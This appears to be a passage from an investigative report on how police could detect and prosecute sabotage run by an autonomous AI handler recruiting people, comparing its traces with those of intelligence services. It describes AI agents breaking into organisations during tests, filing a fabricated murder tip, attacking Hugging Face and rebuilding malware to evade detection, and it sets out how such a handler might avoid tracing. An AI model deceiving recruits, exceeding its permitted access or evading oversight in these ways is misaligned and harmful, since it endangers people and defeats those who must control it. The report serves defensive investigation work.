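A link to a state can change the charge. The British offence of sabotage under the National Security Act 2023 requires a connection to a foreign power and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors can establish the connection by proving either that the recruit acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known it, or that he intended to benefit one. A recruit whom an AI had fooled into thinking he was helping Russia could therefore still face the charge, even if Russia had no involvement.

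### The case report and where to send it

The case report should give separate answers on whether a model wrote the messages, who chose the target and who could have stopped the operation, because confidence in each answer can differ widely. A reasonable conclusion might read: "A language model very probably wrote the handler's messages. We have not established whether a person ordered the arson." If the report gives probabilities, it should also give the starting figures and show how much the results vary when those figures change.

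The report should also list each company that police asked for records, the dates those records cover, and anything the company said it had deleted or couldn't search. Otherwise a later reader may take "no evidence of a human order" to mean somebody examined a complete log. If police have the agent's instructions, the report should attach every version with its date, and name the model and its version where known.

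The provider is usually the most urgent party to notify, because it can shut down the account, although police may want its records preserved first. The provider may not know that anything is wrong, and victims do not always notice either. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them. If the recruit was paid through a marketplace or an exchange, those firms need to be told as well.

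A developer may not contact police promptly. Anthropic told police about the false murder tip in Philadelphia nine days after discovering it. The US State Department said an Anthropic agent had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police*.

If a state may be involved, the case belongs with the national counterintelligence service, and a computer break-in should also go to the national cybersecurity agency. Regulators have a narrower role. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, so police who tell the developer may trigger that duty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instructed the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a channel for developers and the public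 to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone, but a fire in an empty warehouse might not qualify.

Several research bodies collect cases so that others can learn from them. METR adds new incidents to its catalogue as it finds them. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. Its *Report 6893* (2026) belongs to an entry on MJ Rathbun, an agent that "allegedly" published the article, according to the entry's title. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs an incident monitor. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) carries an AI-generated summary and a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views, so the entry isn't an official finding about who was responsible.

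None of these collections can compel a company to hand over records or switch off an agent. Their entries are also public, so police should hold back the account names, wallet addresses and details of the target while the handler may still be recruiting.

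## Whether an AI handler leaves fewer traces than an intelligence service

An intelligence service and an autonomous AI handler would leave evidence in different places. The people in an intelligence service travel, phone one another, keep files and occasionally change sides. An AI handler does none of this, but it needs a computer to generate every word it sends, and somebody owns that computer and pays for its electricity.

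| Source of evidence | Intelligence service | Autonomous AI handler |
|---|---|---|
| People who know about the operation | Officers, superiors and middlemen, any of whom may defect, talk or get caught | Perhaps nobody, or an owner who doesn't know about the crime |
| Travel and meetings | Border records, camera footage, phone records, witnesses | None, unless it hires somebody to travel |
| Earlier operations | Known units, officers, aliases and methods | Reused accounts, wallets, instructions and turns of phrase |
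| Written records | Orders, reports and budgets in a state archive | Prompts, replies, reasoning and memory files, if anyone kept them |
| Money | A state budget, often passing through brokers | An owner's card or a wallet, which may also pay for computing |
| Equipment | Phones and laptops that an officer can replace | A computer that must run whenever the handler writes |
| Legal protection | Home territory, and sometimes diplomatic immunity | Only what the computer's owner and location provide |
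| Repeating the decision | Impossible | Possible if the model, its instructions and its inputs survive |

### What exposed the Leipzig plot

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives hit the wing of a Ukrainian An-124 cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany. The explosives did not go off, and a bus driver found the drone several hours later. The plane was empty but had recently carried ammunition. Germany's interior minister said the evidence pointed to Russia. In *The GRU's dud drone*, published two months later, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) named people they held responsible.

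Dobrokhotov and Grozev's evidence included a photograph from January of a GRU colonel walking through Moscow with an arms dealer. The dealer's phone records show that on 13 July he called Oleg Levushkin, a small-business owner from Pskov whose Latvian citizenship let him enter the EU freely. Dobrokhotov and Grozev also connected other operatives in the plot to earlier sabotage in Poland. According to Meduza's *The Telegraph identifies Russian biker Oleg Levushkin as suspected organizer* (2026), the British newspaper linked the plot to a GRU unit whose officers are accused of poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal.

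The photograph and phone records don't show what anyone said, and Dobrokhotov and Grozev admit that they don't know what the men in the photograph discussed. But the records gave them names to investigate. If the phone records came from Russia, as seems likely, no German warrant could have obtained them, but a state's secrets can still leak from territory that foreign courts can't reach.

An AI handler would have left no such photograph or phone bill. But it would still have needed somebody to bring the drone within range of the plane, and investigators could have examined that person's passport, phone and personal history.

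Most of the handlers behind the arrests since 2022 don't travel either. Sahuquillo reports that Russia lost many agents through expulsions after the invasion of Ukraine. According to RUSI's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that Russia was turning to criminals and volunteers as its traditional covert network degraded. Having no body gives an AI little advantage over a handler who uses Telegram from Moscow. Its main advantage is that it may have no colleagues or acquaintances.

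A human handler's friends and relatives can be important sources for investigators, and an AI handler would have none. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, names a Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia as the recruiter of at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026) describes a European Broadcasting Union investigation into what appears to be the same network. The reporters say they obtained classified documents and spoke to dozens of investigators, intelligence officers and people connected to the suspects.

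### Why an AI might be harder to trace

An intelligence service's own staff can do it serious damage. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold trainees' names to Moscow. Mulligan, a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, thinks a similar betrayal could now be catastrophic, because AI makes it easy to watch every officer whose name a rival knows. If an AI handler has no human staff, a rival has nobody there to recruit as an informant.

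Somebody may still know what an AI handler is doing. Employees at the model's provider may review flagged conversations, and a hosting company's technicians may notice odd traffic. The argument that an AI handler leaves fewer traces is strongest for an open-weight model running on a hijacked computer, or on a private one whose owner isn't paying attention. If the handler consists of several copies of an agent, they need a way to coordinate. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages and files when they attacked Hugging Face, and police who found similar records would learn much of what a defector could tell them.

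An AI handler's recruits could also inform on it. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warns that people who discover they risked their lives for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating with it. An arrested recruit who felt betrayed might be more willing to talk to the police.

An AI can easily create new identities. Facial recognition can match an officer's alias to old photographs online, and SCSP considers the traditional rule of one alias per country obsolete. An AI could run many personas at once, each with its own history and social media profiles. SCSP also reports that Iranian operators sometimes reuse well-developed personas, which helps investigators link cases. An AI that can build a new persona in minutes has less reason to reuse one.

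But giving a persona a new name doesn't change the computer it runs on. Fifty personas on one provider account lead to one customer record, and fifty on one rented server share a disk. Easily created personas therefore confuse police most when the police have only the recruits' phones, and much less once they reach a provider or a host.

An AI could also divide the work among many people who each know very little. SCSP expects one system to manage hundreds of conversations with potential recruits, far more than an officer could. Each arrest might then reveal only one errand. But if the AI had 200 recruits, police could seize and examine any of their phones, wherever the model runs.

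The strongest argument for fewer traces is that an AI handler can run without a provider, so investigators would have no company to send a reverse prompt warrant to. But the handler still needs a machine powerful enough to run a capable model, an internet connection, somewhere to store its memory, and money to pay for them.

Each of these needs can draw attention to the handler. A cloud company may question a new customer who rents many expensive processors, and security staff may notice one machine exchanging messages with a chat service at all hours. If the machine fails and nobody has a copy of its memory, the handler loses track of its recruits, whereas a human officer whose laptop fails can buy another and carry on.

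### Why an AI might leave better evidence

An officer who briefs a recruit in a park may leave no record except two people's memories. Mulligan expects such old methods to become more useful as AI makes electronic communication less trustworthy. These methods include dead drops and brush passes, in which two people exchange something as they walk past each other. An AI would have to hire someone to do either, and send that person instructions through a computer. Everything an AI handler contributes to an operation therefore exists as data at some point.

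Where the model ran determines whether the data still exists a month later. The argument that an AI handler leaves complete transcripts is strong for an agent that escaped from a developer's test, reasonable for one on an ordinary provider account, and very weak for an open-weight model whose software keeps no logs.

Police can also get a court to order an American or European company to hand over records, which they can't do with the GRU. This works only if they can find the company and it is in a country that cooperates. With a warrant, police can copy the disk of a server in Frankfurt without anybody's agreement, whereas an intelligence officer may have diplomatic immunity and, if arrested, can refuse to answer questions.

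### Running the model again

Investigators can try to put a model back in the same situation, with the same orders and information, to see whether it would choose the same warehouse, which is impossible with a GRU officer. They can delete one message from a transcript to test whether that message mattered, or rerun the operation from the start to test whether a set of instructions tends to produce the crime.

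To rerun the model, investigators would need its exact version, settings, instructions and memory files, and a record of what it received from outside, such as search results and the recruit's replies. They would also need to replace its messaging account and wallet with simulations, so that it couldn't hire anyone during the test. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so no run will repeat the original exactly. Investigators therefore have to run the model many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

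Suppose an agent's owner gives police a harmless instruction file, but the police suspect that the agent used an earlier, more aggressive version. They run each version 100 times. The suspected version produces an order for arson in 40 runs, and the owner's version never does. This doesn't prove that the true rate for the owner's version is zero, because a rate of 3 per cent would still produce no arson orders in 100 runs about 5 per cent of the time. Even at 3 per cent, though, an arson order would be about 13 times as likely under the suspected version (40 / 3), which is useful evidence against the owner's account.

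A rare decision is harder to reproduce. If an agent would order a fire once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 runs would produce no such order. Yet if 100,000 people gave agents similar instructions, about 100 agents would order a fire. Reruns that produce no order therefore can't show that the model was incapable of giving one. If a rerun does produce the order, it shows that the instructions were enough to lead to it, but a person may still have ordered the fire some other way. The model may also behave differently if the simulation is unconvincing.

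How easily police can rerun an AI handler depends on where its model was hosted. A provider has to keep the old version and agree to run it, and it may have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial. Police can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it for as long as they like. An open-weight handler on a private machine therefore leaves the fewest records at a company but is also the easiest to rerun, provided police find the machine before anybody wipes it. If they had only the recruit's phone, they would have to guess the handler's instructions, and a rerun would establish very little.

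### A state service that uses AI

An intelligence service could use AI to talk to recruits while keeping the records in its own country. Mulligan and SCSP recommend that American agencies adopt AI for human intelligence, but neither describes a system that already handles recruits. Mulligan makes few claims about current operations and leaves out covert action, which would include sabotage.

SCSP proposes an AI that finds promising people, starts conversations and builds trust, while officers approve the important decisions. In a fictional example set in 2028, the AI exchanges messages with a foreign researcher for a week before an officer takes over and arranges a meeting. A human would have to approve any risky task, including any that involves physical activity. Mulligan suggests a smaller role, in which an AI would handle first contact with walk-ins, people who arrive unannounced offering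 to spy.

Police who arrested a recruit from such an operation would find much the same evidence as with an autonomous handler, because the officer's approval would be recorded only in the service's files. SCSP wants those files to be unusually complete, with every message, a short explanation of the AI's reasons for sending it, and the name of an officer responsible for the operation. They would be very strong evidence for a prosecutor, but they would be stored on a secure government network beyond the reach of any foreign court.

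The logs would also create a new weakness. SCSP says the worst outcome would be an adversary breaking in to see whom the AI is talking to, or to manipulate it. One successful break-in could reveal hundreds of recruits, compared with the dozen a defecting officer might be able to name. SCSP also proposes that the CIA lend its system to other American agencies, which would concentrate the risk further. A less careful service could keep fewer logs, but it would have trouble checking what its AI had promised people.

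In 2025 SCSP described Russian services as cautious users of AI that relied mainly on experienced officers. That description is out of date, at least for hacking. Kitson's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (2026) covers an Anthropic report on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group attacked more than 20 organisations between December 2025 and August 2026. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) is more careful about the identification, saying that Anthropic called it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard.

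According to RUSI, the group's agents monitored whether security products had detected their malware and rebuilt it without help if they had. People still made important decisions about targets. RUSI says there is no evidence that Russia already uses autonomous agents to manage a coordinated campaign to test how NATO responds.

The hackers may have been safe from arrest, but they used a model run by Anthropic, an American company, which could study their work and publish a report on it. If they had run an open-weight model on a server in Moscow, Anthropic would have had no records of it. An intelligence service can automate its conversations and keep them under state protection only if it controls the computer that runs the model.

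Russia may not think leaving fewer traces is worth the trouble. RUSI argues that Russia seems willing to tolerate some exposure, since proving Russian responsibility doesn't settle how NATO should respond. A service with that attitude might adopt AI because it is cheap and use whichever commercial model works best, which would give investigators a better chance of finding records.

Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) reports that several European services are also testing an AI tool that helps them pick out potential recruits inside Russian services. They are testing it on data from Moscow's Bauman University, which the article describes as the school of Russian military intelligence.

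Mulligan also suggests in a footnote that a surveillance AI hunting for spies could pay people nearby a small fee to take a photograph or inspect a piece of litter that might be a dead drop. To the recruit, this job could look exactly like reconnaissance for a saboteur. Police who arrested the recruit might have caught someone unknowingly working for a counterintelligence service.

### What several arrests can show

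Comparing cases can reveal a common source that no single recruit knew about. Čilić's *Požari, dronovi i grafiti* describes similar incidents across Europe that seemed unconnected until investigators or governments linked them to Russia. The New Indian Express' *Kyiv says exposed Russian 'sabotage network' operating in Ukraine, EU* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Ukraine announced that its forces and Poland's had uncovered one network preparing attacks in both Ukraine and the EU. A police force that knew only of the suspects in its own country might have treated them as a separate group.

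A feature shared across cases is useful only if it is rare among unrelated cases. *Recruited via Telegram* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports an FSB claim that 56 Russians detained since July 2025 had committed crimes under pressure from Ukrainian intelligence and had all used the same dating service. Novinky's *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* calls the service a dating chatbot, but the FSB blamed Ukrainian intelligence for the recruitment, not an AI. Even if the figure is accurate, it means little unless we know how many people detained for similar crimes had never used the service.

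A wallet that paid two recruits is usually a better link, unless it belongs to an exchange or a broker. Shared wording can also link recruits. If recruits in Vilnius and Gdańsk both received a story about a fictitious insurance inspector called Marek Zieliński, the same handler may have written to both, because a language model tends to reuse certain names and phrases when it gets similar requests many times.

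Unrelated criminals who use the same model might get stories with the same character, Marek. An analyst can test this by asking the model for 1,000 similar stories. If Marek appears in 200 of them, the match is weak evidence of a common handler. If he never appears, the two matching stories more probably came from the same instructions, memory or human-written template.

Timing can also link recruits. If several handlers' accounts stop sending messages during an outage at one AI provider, or their writing style changes on the day the provider replaces a model, police have a reason to approach that company first. They should check that the messaging app was working when the messages stopped.

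These comparisons are much more likely to reveal a link when one office holds all the chats. Suppose ten recruits had the same handler, and any two of their chats have a 2 per cent chance of containing a recognisable link. Ten chats make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one link is 1 − 0.98^45, or about 60 per cent. If five countries hold two chats each and don't share them, they can compare only five pairs in total, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

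The first figure is somewhat optimistic because the pairs aren't independent. If the handler avoids repeating itself, all 45 comparisons may fail together. More comparisons also produce more accidental matches. Fifty unrelated cases make 1,225 pairs, so if one pair in 1,000 matches by chance, analysts should expect about one false link.

### The chance of discovery

Suppose that each arrest has a 2 per cent chance of exposing an AI handler. This figure is invented, since nobody has enough cases to measure the real one. The chance that at least one of 50 arrests exposes the handler is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent at 35 arrests and reaches 90 per cent at 114.

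Fifty arrests is also a lot for one handler. ICCT counted 172 perpetrators over four years, or about 43 a year for all handlers across Europe. With a dozen recruits, the number UNITED24 Media attributes to the dance instructor, the chance of discovery would be only about 22 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the arrests are independent and that someone asks the question each time. The result changes considerably if either assumption fails.

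| Assumption | Chance of discovery after 50 arrests |
|---|---|
| Each arrest has an independent 2% chance, and police always ask | 64% |
| The same, but police ask in one case in five | 18% |
| Even odds that useful records exist; if they do, each arrest has a 4% chance, and otherwise none | 44% |

In the last row, the average chance of discovery per arrest is still 2 per cent. But if the model runs on a computer that keeps no records, every arrest will fail to expose it for the same reason. The overall chance of discovery therefore can't exceed 50 per cent, however many recruits police arrest.

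The chance of a false discovery also grows with the number of cases. If police wrongly conclude in 1 per cent of cases that a human handler was an autonomous AI, they have a 39 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 cases. They should therefore have a provider's records or a seized server before they announce that a handler was an AI.

Police may not ask whether the handler was an AI, because they don't need to know that to convict a recruit who knowingly set a fire. If the recruit pleads guilty, investigators may never examine the chat closely. A detective who finds messages in Russian and a cryptocurrency payment also has a familiar explanation, that a Russian intelligence service was responsible. To look further, police would have to pay an analyst and send requests abroad for chat records that the provider may already have deleted.

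A local police force may record an operative's case as ordinary arson and never send the chat with the handler to a national office that could compare it with others. Adding a question about AI to the standard case form would take little effort, as would saving a full export of the chat for later comparison. A counterintelligence service that identified an AI handler might still keep the discovery from the public so that it could watch the account and find the other recruits.
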